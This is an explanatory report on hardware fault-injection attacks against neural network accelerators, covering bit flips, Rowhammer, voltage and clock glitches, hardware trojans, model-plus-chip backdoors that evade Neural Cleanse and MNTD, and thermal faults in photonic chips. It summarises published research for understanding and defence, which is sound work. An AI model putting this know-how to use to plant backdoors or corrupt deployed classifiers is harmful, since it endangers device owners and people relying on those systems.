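# Hardware fault-injection attacks on neural network accelerators

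## What is a neural network accelerator, and what is a fault attack on one?

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to do a neural network's multiplications and additions quickly. Phones, cameras, cars and data centres use accelerators to run networks faster, or with less electricity, than a general-purpose processor could. A fault-injection attack on an accelerator deliberately disturbs the hardware so that it stores or computes a wrong value. An attacker might heat the chip, disrupt its clock or power supply, or flip bits in its memory. The resulting errors can make even a well-designed, well-trained network give a wrong answer to a genuine input.

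### From an image to an answer

Image classification is the usual test case in this field, and it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An image goes in and a list of scores comes out, one for each possible class; the class with the highest score is the answer. Between the two lie layers of artificial neurons. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, give the calculation for one neuron as a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function:

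yⱼ = f(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the values from the previous layer, known as activations. The Wᵢⱼ are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is the activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The weights are set in advance by training. Running the trained network on new inputs is called inference, and most fault attacks target this stage.

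In hardware, the basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which reads a weight, an activation and the running total from memory, multiplies the first two, adds the product to the total, and writes the total back. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs 724 million of these steps, each with three memory reads and one write. Sze and colleagues calculate that this would require nearly 3 billion accesses to a separate memory chip if no values were stored closer, and that keeping values near the arithmetic units and reusing them can reduce the number to 61 million. An access to off-chip memory can use several orders of magnitude more energy than the computation, so a good deal of accelerator design aims to move weights less often.

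Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes how one commercial accelerator runs a neural network. The host computer puts the input in a queue, and the chip copies it into high-bandwidth memory. The chip then loads the weights from that memory into a grid of multiply-accumulate units and streams the input through the grid. Each unit passes its result to the next without accessing memory. A separate vector unit applies the activation functions. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs until the last layer produces the scores.

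Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Softmax doesn't change the ranking. The last operation, argmax, picks the position of the largest number. Some hardware designs skip softmax and go straight to argmax.

A wrong value can enter anywhere along this route:

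- **Stored weights.** A bit may change in memory, or on the wires between memory and chip. Inference hardware does not normally update its weights, so, as Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, point out, one corrupted weight can affect every later request.
- **Intermediate values.** A corrupted activation spoils the image in progress. The next image brings fresh activations.
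- **Arithmetic.** The weight and the activation may both be correct, but if the clock ticks before an adder has settled, the next circuit picks up an unfinished sum.
- **Final selection.** Every layer may have computed correctly, and a fault in softmax or argmax can still change the class that comes out.

Researchers have injected faults into stored weights, activation functions, multiply-accumulate circuits, softmax and argmax, according to a table of physical attacks in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026).

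### Digital, resistive and photonic hardware

Digital accelerators represent every number as a pattern of bits. The most familiar is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a general-purpose processor with thousands of arithmetic units. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, which makes it popular for research prototypes. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its circuits fixed for one job. Google's TPU is an ASIC, and recent versions have grids of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units. Digital arithmetic normally gives the same bits every time for the same inputs and order of operations, so a difference between two such runs is evidence of an error. This test is less reliable for the analogue machines in the next two paragraphs, because their results always vary a little.

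Resistive-memory accelerators multiply where they store the weights. Their basic component is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. A designer stores a weight as the device's conductance G (the inverse of resistance) and applies the input as a voltage V. By Ohm's law the current is G × V, the product the network needs. Currents that meet on one wire add up. If 1 volt is applied across a conductance of 3 millisiemens and 2 volts across a conductance of 1 millisiemens, the shared wire carries 3 + 2 = 5 milliamps, which is the weighted sum, computed without a separate adder. A grid of these devices, called a crossbar, multiplies a whole matrix by a vector in one step. Conductance cannot be negative, so the design in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) represents each weight as the difference between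 the conductances of two devices. This way of computing is sensitive to device variation. Sze and colleagues note that resistive devices differ from one another and from one cycle to the next, and that converting between analogue and digital signals adds overhead.

Photonic accelerators perform matrix multiplication by passing light through tunable optical components. In the arrangement that *LuxIA* (2025) describes, electronics then apply the activation function. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the mainstream design is a mesh of Mach-Zehnder interferometers, which split light between two outputs depending on a phase difference. An alternative design uses microring resonators, tiny ring-shaped waveguides that each act on one wavelength. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that both designs generally keep the same weights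 for many inputs because precise tuning is slow or resource-intensive. Where small heaters do the tuning, the chip has to hold a temperature steady to preserve each stored weight.

### Accidents, attacks and adversarial examples

Hardware faults also occur without an attack. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to fault injection for beginners, traces the subject to a 1975 paper that reported four upsets from cosmic rays in 17 years of satellite operation. It also cites an electronic voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray strike. Flipping a single bit in a counter can add exactly that number, which is 2¹².

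An accidental fault and a deliberate one can look identical in the circuit, and some laboratories use attack equipment to imitate natural disturbances. But cosmic rays strike at random, while an attacker may be able to choose the moment, the component or even the bit. Reliability studies therefore address a narrower question, and the average damage from random errors is a poor guide to the damage from the worst one. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026), for example, deals with random hardware faults and treats attacks that target specific weights as separate.

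Fault attacks also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully calculated changes that cause a correctly working network to misclassify them. In *New Passive and Active Attacks on Deep Neural Networks in Medical Applications*, Gongye, Li and colleagues (2020) tried both on a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In one attack, they added noise to the images that was too faint for a person to notice. In the other, they left the images unchanged and disturbed the GPU's operating voltage and frequency, which silently corrupted the calculation and significantly lowered accuracy. A filter that screens incoming images might catch the noise, but it can't detect the second attack because the images are unaltered.

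How long a fault lasts matters as much as where it occurs. A transient fault ends with the computation it disturbed. A permanent fault is a physical defect, such as a resistive memory cell stuck at one value. Some faults fall between the two, because a brief disturbance can leave a wrong value in undamaged memory. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, saw this when they applied single electromagnetic pulses to a commercial accelerator the size of a USB stick. Some pulses had no measurable effect, some slightly reduced accuracy, and some hung the device until the experimenters power-cycled it. Others reduced accuracy to below five percent for every later inference until someone reloaded the model.

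Attackers also differ in whether they want targeted misclassification, where they force the model to output a class they chose, or untargeted misclassification, where any wrong class will do. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) uses the same distinction, but not all papers do. Hommes and colleagues point to an FPGA attack whose creators used "targeted" for the class they made the chip skip, although they did not control which class replaced it. Under the stricter definition, the attack by Hommes and colleagues is the only one in their table that counts as targeted.

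### What one flipped bit can do

Many accelerators store each weight as an 8-bit integer in two's complement, which covers the range from −128 to 127. The eight bits, from left to right, are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight +5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, which is 4, while flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

Suppose this weight belongs to the last layer of a classifier, where it multiplies an activation of 10 and so contributes 50 to the score for "cat". The total score for "cat" is 300, and the runner-up, "dog", has 250. Flipping the lowest bit reduces the contribution to 40, and "cat" still wins, 290 to 250. Flipping the top bit changes the contribution to −1,230, which lowers the score for "cat" to −980, so the classifier outputs "dog".

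| Stored bits | Weight | Contribution | "Cat" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000101 (correct) | 5 | 50 | 300 | cat |
| 00000100 (lowest bit flipped) | 4 | 40 | 290 | cat |
| 10000101 (top bit flipped) | −123 | −1,230 | −980 | dog |

The example largely explains why networks tolerate many small errors but few large ones. An error too small to change which score is highest does not affect the argmax. Small random errors also tend to cancel, since some raise a sum and others lower it. If a thousand weights each move by one unit in a random direction, and all the activations are equal, the sum typically shifts as much as if one weight had moved by about 32 units (the square root of 1,000), whereas flipping the top bit of a single weight moves that weight by 128 units.

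A bit flip can change a floating-point weight far more than an 8-bit integer weight. Floating-point format stores a number as a fraction and a power of two. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625. Flipping one of the minor bits of the fraction changes this number by less than a hundred-thousandth, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 5 × 10³⁷. No flip can push an 8-bit integer outside its range, so a network's exposure to faults depends in good part on its number format.

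Hong and colleagues quantify this contrast in the same paper. They cite an earlier test in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They then flipped individual bits in 19 models that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Most of the models (all 19, by the count in the paper's introduction) had at least one parameter in which flipping a particular bit reduced accuracy by over 90%. The team estimated that 40 to 50% of a model's parameters contained a bit that would reduce accuracy by more than 10% if flipped. Most of the 32 bits in a parameter, however, are harmless to flip.

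### From ciphers to classifiers

Fault attacks began in cryptography, where the goal was to extract a secret. In *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (2001), an analysis first presented in 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that a single faulty signature is enough to break a common sped-up version of RSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. Other researchers soon extended the idea to ciphers such as DES and AES. Ciphers are good targets because they scramble data so thoroughly that one wrong bit in a key affects everything the key touches. Neural networks don't spread errors this way, and Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker generally has to work out which faults would hurt a given network most, because random ones may have little effect.

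*Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) extended fault attacks to neural networks. Its attack assumed full knowledge of the network and was simulated in software, so it did not show whether anyone could produce the required faults in a real chip. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) tested this by aiming a laser at a cheap microcontroller running a small three-layer network. Faults in the activation functions had clean, repeatable effects. A ReLU neuron output zero whatever its input, and a neuron using tanh, a function with outputs between −1 and 1, gave its correct output with the sign reversed. The attack failed on softmax, where the faulty chip returned either nothing or invalid values.

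The team then simulated the effects of such faults on classifiers of handwritten digits. The results suggest that these networks can tolerate many faults. To cause misclassification more than 50% of the time, an attacker had to disturb at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if they used tanh, and three quarters if they used ReLU. Even then, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave. These misclassification rates come from simulation, and the physical experiment showed only that faults in a network's computation were possible.

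Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly activating nearby rows, soon let attackers inject faults without physical contact with the machine. Physical attacks have spread slowly from microcontrollers to dedicated hardware. Of the 18 entries in the table by Hommes and colleagues, 13 concern microcontrollers, four concern FPGAs, and one concerns a commercial neural network accelerator. Much of the physical evidence therefore comes from small general-purpose processors that run a network as ordinary software, one instruction at a time. A fault that skips an instruction on such a processor may have no equivalent in a grid of multipliers, which has no instructions to skip.

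## What access and knowledge do published attacks assume?

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, what the attacker knows about the network, and what the attacker wants. A researcher aiming a laser at an opened chip and a stranger renting part of a cloud FPGA may both make a classifier give a wrong answer, but the accelerator's owner needs different defences against them, and a 90% success rate for one attack isn't directly comparable to a 90% success rate for the other.

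### Which hardware can the owner still trust?

In their survey from MIT, Lee and colleagues classify attacks by how much of the hardware remains trustworthy. They describe three scenarios.

Sometimes an attacker cannot reach the accelerator chip but can reach the separate memory chips that hold the weights, or the bus, which is the set of wires between memory and accelerator. An attacker who can get close to the memory can flip bits with electromagnetic pulses or a laser. A remote attacker may be able to flip them with Rowhammer, and someone who taps the bus can alter data on its way to the accelerator. Some manufacturers stack the memory inside the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed bus to tap, so some threat models for GPUs treat stacked memory as trusted. However, removing the exposed bus does not by itself prevent Rowhammer, which needs no access to the wires.

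Some attacks assume that the attacker can disturb the accelerator itself through its clock, its power supply, or pulses aimed at its circuits. This usually requires physical access, except on hardware that several customers share.

Both of these scenarios assume that the factory built the chip as its designer intended. In the last scenario, however, someone has added a hardware trojan, a malicious change made to the chip during design or manufacture.

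### Five positions an attacker may hold

The survey's scheme describes where the fault occurs. How the attacker reached that location also matters, because it determines what the owner could have done about the attack.

The most common assumption in laboratory work is that the attacker physically possesses the device. Such access is often not the owner's fault, since a roadside camera has to stand where strangers can reach it, and the buyer of a device may be the attacker. But owners can make the mistake of relying on a locked case, or on a chip that doesn't detect disturbances in its power supply. Hommes and colleagues assume an attacker who buys an identical board, practises on it, and later only needs to bring a probe close to the real device. Laser attacks are more demanding because the attacker has to open the chip's package and have laboratory equipment.

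Some attacks assume that the attacker is a co-tenant, meaning another customer on the same hardware. If a cloud provider lets several customers load circuits onto one FPGA, a malicious circuit can disturb the shared power supply enough to corrupt another customer's arithmetic. On GPUs, the concern is Rowhammer in shared memory. Both attacks require that the provider hasn't isolated its customers well enough. The model's owner can't inspect the co-tenants and can only avoid them by paying for hardware that nobody else uses.

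Some attackers control the circuits that tune or manage the accelerator, such as the heaters on a photonic chip or the small separate controller that manages power and cooling in many servers. They can cause a fault without touching the chip. Attackers get this control either because the owner left a control interface open to outsiders or because the owner bought a chip whose controls were already compromised. The MIT scheme has no separate category for this kind of access, although it matters a good deal for photonic hardware, where researchers have studied trojans that heat microrings.

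Privileged software, such as the operating system, controls the whole host computer. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls it can potentially read whatever the host sends to the accelerator without attacking the hardware. Such an attacker can often overwrite a weight directly, too, so there is less reason to flip one of its bits through fault injection. Fault injection becomes worthwhile where the hardware protects the weights from the operating system. Privileged software may also control voltage and clock frequency, the settings that Gongye and colleagues disturbed in their GPU attack. An attacker can gain this control through an ordinary security failure by the owner, such as an unpatched system or a stolen password.

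An attacker in the supply chain is the hardest to defend against. A chip may contain circuit blocks from several vendors, and an outside factory (a foundry) usually makes it. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, note that one dishonest vendor or foundry is often enough to compromise the chip. To check a finished chip, the buyer would have to image it layer by layer under an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit, and recognise a malicious part in an unfamiliar design. Warnecke and colleagues consider this out of reach in practice. Even a government with the resources could examine only a few samples.

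| Attacker's position | Typical fault | Knowledge needed | Accelerators studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Clock or voltage glitch, electromagnetic pulse, laser fault | Sometimes none; for precise faults, an identical device to practise on | Microcontrollers, FPGAs, one commercial accelerator |
| Co-tenant | Disturbed power supply, Rowhammer | For chosen bit flips, the weights and their storage format | Shared FPGAs, GPUs |
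| Tuning or management circuits | Wrong temperature, voltage or clock setting | Which setting affects which component | Photonic chips with microrings |
| Privileged software | Altered weights, unsafe voltage or frequency | Little in advance, since the host can often read the model | GPUs |
| Supply chain | Trojan circuit | Usually the weights, at manufacture or later | FPGAs, simulated digital accelerators, photonic chips |

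Some attacks require two kinds of access. Hommes and colleagues assume an attacker who tampers with the model before deployment and later stands near the device with a pulse generator.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Lee and colleagues explain that this difference matters more for neural networks than in cryptography, where ciphers are public standards and an attacker lacks only the key. Neural networks differ in their layers, number formats and weights, so a black-box attacker has to work out much of this before choosing a useful fault.

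Stealing that information from an accelerator is difficult because thousands of multiplications run at once, and measurements of the chip's power consumption show only their combined effect. Many published attacks therefore recover the arrangement of the layers but not the individual weights. This difficulty doesn't protect a model deployed from a public repository, since anyone can download the same weights.

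Breier and colleagues list misclassification, copying the model, planting a backdoor, and denial of service as attackers' goals. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker presents a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. Breier and colleagues give little weight to denial of service because cutting the power is generally an easier way to stop a device than injecting a fault.

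### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan normally has a trigger circuit, which detects a rare event, and a payload circuit, which then carries out the attack. Published trojans for neural network accelerators differ mostly in how much the attacker knows about the network when the chip is made.

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes what it calls the first hardware trojans for neural networks. It assumes that the attacker is a dishonest manufacturer making a chip with the trained network built into its circuits, and so knows every weight but not the training or test data. The attacker picks one input image as the trigger. When the chip processes that image, the trojan changes the outputs of a few neurons in one layer, and the error spreads through later layers to the network's final output.

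Clements and Lao tested the idea in software on a seven-layer classifier of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Changing an average of 0.03% of the fifth layer's neurons, or about two of 5,880, was enough to alter the answer every time. In the abstract, they describe this as forcing a chosen class, but their results table gives 0.03% for the untargeted attack. Forcing a chosen class took 0.39% of the same layer, or about 23 neurons, and worked 99% of the time.

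*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by a chip foundry. Designers can use logic locking to protect against a foundry making and selling extra copies of a chip. Locking makes part of the circuit depend on a secret key, and a wrong key causes errors for certain inputs. In the attack, the foundry would sell extra chips with a wrong key chosen so that the errors fall mainly on one class of image. The foundry needs the locked circuit design and a working chip on which it can test the locked parts, but it doesn't need to know the network's weights.

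In simulation, with one locked neuron in the largest of three networks, the chosen key reduced accuracy on the attacker's class by 74 percentage points and on the other classes by an average of 1.7. An attempt to steer the errors towards a chosen wrong class, using a smaller network, raised the probability of that class by only 1.15 percentage points on average. A wrong key determines when an error occurs but not how large it is, so the attacker has little control over which wrong class the network outputs.

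Most manufacturers don't know which networks their customers will run. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a trojan that stays inactive until someone programs it after the chip is in use. They built it into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA board with a network that recognises traffic signs. The trojan replaces 30 of the network's weights as they enter the chip. The network then classifies a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a trigger patch covers 6.25% of the image.

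The attack succeeded 78.15% of the time. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 94%, the same as the unmodified network after quantization, which converts weights to the shorter numbers the accelerator requires. Quantization also weakened the backdoor. Changing seven weights had given 90% success before quantization, but on the accelerator the rate levelled off at 83% no matter how many weights the team changed. The trojan added less than 1% to the circuit and no delay. The main obstacle is access, because the attacker has to compromise the design and later reach a deployed device to extract the model and program the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues think this is realistic for governments and multinational corporations.

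*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons so that they produce unusually large values when the trigger is in the image. On its own, the model still classifies that image correctly. A small circuit on the chip monitors those neurons, and when their values are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others. The circuits can be tiny because the model does the difficult work of recognising the trigger.

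The attack by Amgain and colleagues requires all the network's weights, a handful of ordinary images, and access to the foundry or design house. They tested it on four image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using a trigger of three by three pixels. With one altered neuron and the malicious circuits, the network assigned every image containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. With three altered neurons in different layers, which are harder to find by inspection, the rate was 93 to 100%. Without the malicious circuits, it was at most 0.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points.

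Two programs that look for tampered models, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, flagged none of the altered networks. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that causes misclassification, and the altered networks contain no such pattern until the chip adds the other half of the attack. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor either. Triggered images still carry their correct labels, so training processes them like ordinary examples.

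The evidence that the chip half of the attack evades detection is weaker than the evidence for the model half, which Amgain and colleagues measured. They estimated the size of the circuits with commercial design software for an older 45-nanometre process, rather than manufacturing a chip, and found at most 0.1% extra area. Extra power was below 0.1% for two of the three accelerators but 3.4% for the third, a very compact design that used little power to begin with. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide these differences, but they ran no hardware detection tests.

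### Why accuracy tests miss trojans

If none of the ordinary images in an accuracy test contains the trigger, the trojan stays inactive and the chip scores about as well as an unmodified one. Clements and Lao found that their trojans left every prediction on the test data unchanged. The other backdoors cause small accuracy losses, which are easy to attribute to quantization. Quantization alone lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy by three percentage points. More test images would help only if one of them resembled the trigger. Amgain and colleagues also describe triggers with a counter that keeps the trojan inactive until the chip has run for months, so even an image containing the trigger pattern would not expose it during acceptance testing.

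Defenders can also miss an attack by testing the wrong object. The attack by Warnecke and colleagues alters the model only inside the accelerator, so the stored file stays unchanged and passes a cryptographic check. A HAMLOCK model has altered weights but behaves normally on any clean computer.

The logic-locking trojan is easier to detect because its trigger is a whole class of ordinary images. Xu and colleagues used a test set with ten classes of equal size. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points in one class and 1.7 in each of the other nine, which lowers overall accuracy by about nine points. A routine test should reveal that drop if the tester knows what score to expect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger has limited stealth.

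A more promising check is to run the same quantized model in trusted software and compare its outputs with the chip's. Warnecke and colleagues suggest this for their own trojan, although it needs many comparisons and doesn't reveal the trigger. It should work against HAMLOCK too, because the two outputs differ exactly when the attack succeeds, but Amgain and colleagues did not test it. Swarup Bhunia, one of Amgain's co-authors, told Help Net Security, in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, that an effective defence could combine inspecting the finished chip with monitoring the model as it runs.

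### How assumptions change the results

Knowledge of the weights makes the largest difference. Lee and colleagues describe a white-box method that reduces a network to random guessing with 10 to 20 chosen bit flips. In a test that Hong and colleagues cite, thousands of random errors did little harm to a different network. The networks and number formats differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but an attacker with the same equipment and no weights should expect a result closer to that of the random errors. Black-box attacks can still do harm when the attacker doesn't need a specific wrong answer. In one FPGA experiment in the survey, clock glitches in about 0.1% of cycles significantly degraded accuracy, although the attackers knew nothing about the model.

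Researchers also tend to let the attacker choose where the fault lands. A simulation can place a fault in any neuron or bit, but a real pulse affects whatever lies under the probe, and Rowhammer can flip only memory cells that happen to be weak. Hommes and colleagues observe that the clock-glitch studies on FPGAs assume an attacker who has access to the hardware design and can modify the internal clock with great precision. Most people who steal a device have neither the design nor that control over the clock. Results from FPGAs also don't carry over directly to finished commercial chips. Kučerák and colleagues point out that some FPGA faults come from flipping bits in the memory that defines the circuit, and a chip with fixed circuits has no such memory.

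The number of neurons an attack must change also depends on how large an error it can cause. Clements and Lao compared networks whose neuron outputs are limited to between −1 and 1 with networks whose outputs have no fixed upper limit. With random trigger images and a chosen target class, the trojan had to change 1.51% of the fifth layer's neurons in the limited network and 0.09% in the other, about 17 times fewer. A simulated attack that allows arbitrarily large errors will appear to need fewer changes than one that keeps errors within the hardware's range.

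An attack's success also depends on how often the fault works. Hommes and colleagues report that their backdoor reached the chosen class in 95.3 to 100% of cases on small colour photographs. They define this rate to count only runs in which the physical fault had already produced the intended value, and they measure the fault's success separately. If the fault worked in one attempt out of five, a rate of 100% would mean one success in five attempts. They cite an earlier experiment on the Neural Compute Stick 2 in which 21% of electromagnetic injections succeeded. A low rate may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, as Hommes and colleagues argue theirs can, but it matters much more if the device has to misread one particular image as a car drives past.

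Unrealistic assumptions can also make an attacker look weaker. In *AFarePart*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2025) set out to protect networks spread over several accelerators, and their threat model includes insiders, malicious vendors and people with physical access. But their experiments flip bits at random among only the lowest four of each 16-bit number. Flipping all four changes a stored value by at most 15 units, whereas flipping the top bit changes it by 32,768. The experiments are a reasonable test of resistance to electrical noise, but an insider who knew the weights would have no reason to flip only the lowest four bits.

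## How does heat make a photonic accelerator misclassify?

A photonic accelerator multiplies by letting light waves interfere, and the result depends on their phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Heat changes the phase, so small heaters can set the weights, which are the numbers the chip multiplies by. An attacker who can warm part of the chip can therefore change those weights.

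### From temperature to phase

Light crosses a photonic chip through waveguides, which are narrow strips of silicon or another transparent material. Warming silicon raises its refractive index, the factor by which it slows light compared with a vacuum, so light takes slightly longer to pass through a warm stretch and its phase shifts. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes how designers use this effect in a thermo-optic phase shifter, which consists of a micro-heater and the stretch of waveguide it warms. Running a current through the heater changes the light's phase.

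The longer the heated stretch and the greater the temperature rise, the larger the phase shift. *Large-Scale Crosstalk-Corrected Thermo-Optic Phase Shifter Arrays in Silicon Photonics* (2022) gives the formula:

ΔΦ = (2πL / λ) × γ × ΔT

L is the length of the heated stretch, λ is the light's wavelength in a vacuum, γ is the change in refractive index per degree, and ΔT is the temperature rise. For silicon, γ is about 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ per degree Celsius, according to *Integrated astrophotonic phase control for high resolution optical interferometry* (2024), a paper on chips for astronomy. Silicon nitride, another common waveguide material, has a lower γ, so heat changes its refractive index less.

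A shift of π radians is half a cycle, enough to turn a wave's crests into troughs. Setting ΔΦ to π and rearranging gives the temperature rise that produces it:

ΔT = λ / (2Lγ)

For infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a common choice in silicon photonics, and a heated stretch of 100 micrometres, the formula gives a temperature rise of about 42 °C. A stretch twice as long would need half that rise. The astronomy chip has delay lines up to 20 millimetres long, where a rise of one degree shifts the phase by up to 2.4 cycles.

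Producing such a shift takes little power. *Efficient, Compact and Low Loss Thermo-Optic Phase Shifter in Silicon* (2014) describes a working device 61.6 micrometres long that needs about 25 milliwatts to shift the phase by π.

Heat acts slowly compared with the rate at which the chip processes inputs, however. Jahannia, Amirany and Dalir (2026), in *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators*, put the settling time of thermo-optic tuning at 1 to 10 microseconds, while the inputs can change at gigahertz rates. At one gigahertz, a thousand inputs pass through in a microsecond. A thermal fault therefore behaves like a wrong weight that corrupts every input passing through until the waveguide cools. It can't easily corrupt one multiplication and spare the next, as a clock glitch might. Unless the heat has damaged something, the correct weight returns when the temperature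 returns to normal, whereas a flipped bit in memory doesn't correct itself.

### How an MZI turns phase into a number

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer consists of two waveguides, called arms, between two couplers. The first coupler splits the incoming light equally between the arms. A phase shifter on one arm changes the phase of the light in that arm. The second coupler recombines the light, and the phase difference between the arms determines how much of it leaves through each output.

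Suppose light with a power of 1 enters by one input. Each arm receives an amplitude of 1/√2. Light that crosses from one waveguide to the other inside a coupler also shifts by a quarter of a cycle, which the mathematics represents as multiplication by i. If the phase difference between the arms is φ, the amplitudes at the two outputs are (e^(iφ) − 1)/2 and i(e^(iφ) + 1)/2. Power is the square of an amplitude's magnitude, so

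P₁ = sin²(φ/2) and P₂ = cos²(φ/2)

The two outputs always add up to 1, because an ideal MZI only redistributes the light. Adding π to φ adds π/2 to the angle inside the sine and cosine, which swaps sin² and cos² and therefore the two outputs.

| Intended phase difference | Intended split (P₁ / P₂) | Split with 0.1 radians too much | Split with π radians too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 100% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 100% / 0% |
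| π/2 | 50% / 50% | 55% / 45% | 50% / 50% |
| π | 100% / 0% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0% / 100% |

In the 100-micrometre example, a phase error of 0.1 radians corresponds to a temperature change of about 1.3 °C. This hardly affects the power split of an MZI that sends all its light one way, but it shifts the split of an evenly balanced one by five percentage points. By contrast, an error of π completely reverses the split in the first and last rows and leaves the even split unchanged. The light still leaves the balanced MZI with the wrong phase, which can cause errors in the next MZI.

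The split depends only on the phase difference between the two arms. If the arms match and the whole chip warms evenly, both phases shift by the same amount and the split does not change. A small hot spot beside one arm can therefore change the split more than a much larger temperature rise across the entire chip.

### From MZIs to a weight matrix

With a second phase shifter, an MZI can multiply a pair of light signals by any 2-by-2 unitary matrix, meaning one that keeps the total power constant. A mesh of MZIs can build larger unitary matrices from these small ones. A network's weight matrix W is generally not unitary, so designers split it into three factors by a standard method called singular value decomposition:

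W = U Σ Vᴴ

U and Vᴴ are unitary, and each has its own mesh. Σ only scales each signal, so a row of amplifiers or attenuators can implement it. A program converts the trained weights into phases, and an electronic controller sets the phase shifters to those phases.

Light can reach a given output by many routes through the mesh, so weights do not correspond one-to-one with phase shifters, and one wrong phase can change many entries of the matrix. In the widely used Clements layout, a unitary mesh for 16 signals has 120 MZIs, so U and Vᴴ together have 240 MZIs and 480 phase shifters.

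The mesh is also usually much smaller than the network, so the accelerator has to split each layer's matrix into blocks that fit the mesh and process them in turn. *SecONN* (Nishida, Midoh and colleagues, 2024) simulates a 16-by-16 multiplier running a digit classifier whose first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs. By the paper's latency formula, one image takes 945 passes through the multiplier, and a phase shifter that stayed too warm throughout would disturb every pass.

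### How a microring holds a weight

A microring sits next to a straight waveguide. Light builds up in the ring only if a whole number of wavelengths fits around it. A wavelength that fits is on resonance, and the ring diverts it to a separate output called the drop port. Other wavelengths continue along the straight waveguide.

The controller stores a weight by tuning the ring to divert only part of the light at its wavelength. If 70% of that light reaches the detector, the ring has multiplied the input by 0.7. Several rings can share one waveguide, each weighting a different wavelength, and a detector that collects all the wavelengths adds the products.

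Warming a ring raises its refractive index and moves its resonance to a longer wavelength. Jahannia and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1 nanometres per degree. How much that matters depends on how sharp the resonance is. In a simple model, the fraction of light that the ring diverts is

δ² / (d² + δ²)

where d is the distance between the light's wavelength and the resonance, and δ is half the width of the resonance. Take a ring with δ = 0.1 nanometres that is meant to divert all of its own channel. If the ring is one degree too warm, d is 0.1 nanometres and the ring diverts half.

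Further warming also makes the ring pick up more of the neighbouring channel. If the next channel is 1 nanometre away on the long-wavelength side, a correctly tuned ring picks up about 1% of it. When the ring is 5 °C too warm, its resonance sits halfway between the two channels and it diverts just under 4% of each, so it has practically lost its own signal. Jahannia and colleagues warn that a 5 °C difference across a dense system of this kind causes enough crosstalk between wavelengths to ruin the matrix multiplication.

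A ring has no second arm to cancel the shift caused by uniform warming. However, an error in one ring mostly stays in that ring's channel, whereas an error in one MZI spreads through a mesh, so it is unclear which design is safer. A fair comparison needs to run the same networks on both designs under the same disturbance. *Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers Under Laser RIN* (Falkenberg, 2026) provides a framework of this kind for natural drift and laser noise, in which both designs start from identical accuracy on two image classifiers.

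### Where the unwanted heat comes from

Much of the heat comes from the accelerator's normal operation. The heater for one phase shifter also warms the waveguides around it, and this thermal crosstalk occurs even without an attacker. *Resource-efficient crosstalk mitigation for the high-fidelity operation of photonic integrated circuits* (2025) shows how to calculate it with a simulation. The simulation uses the power that one heater dissipates to calculate the temperature across a slice of the chip, then converts temperature into refractive index at each point and calculates the resulting phase shift in every waveguide.

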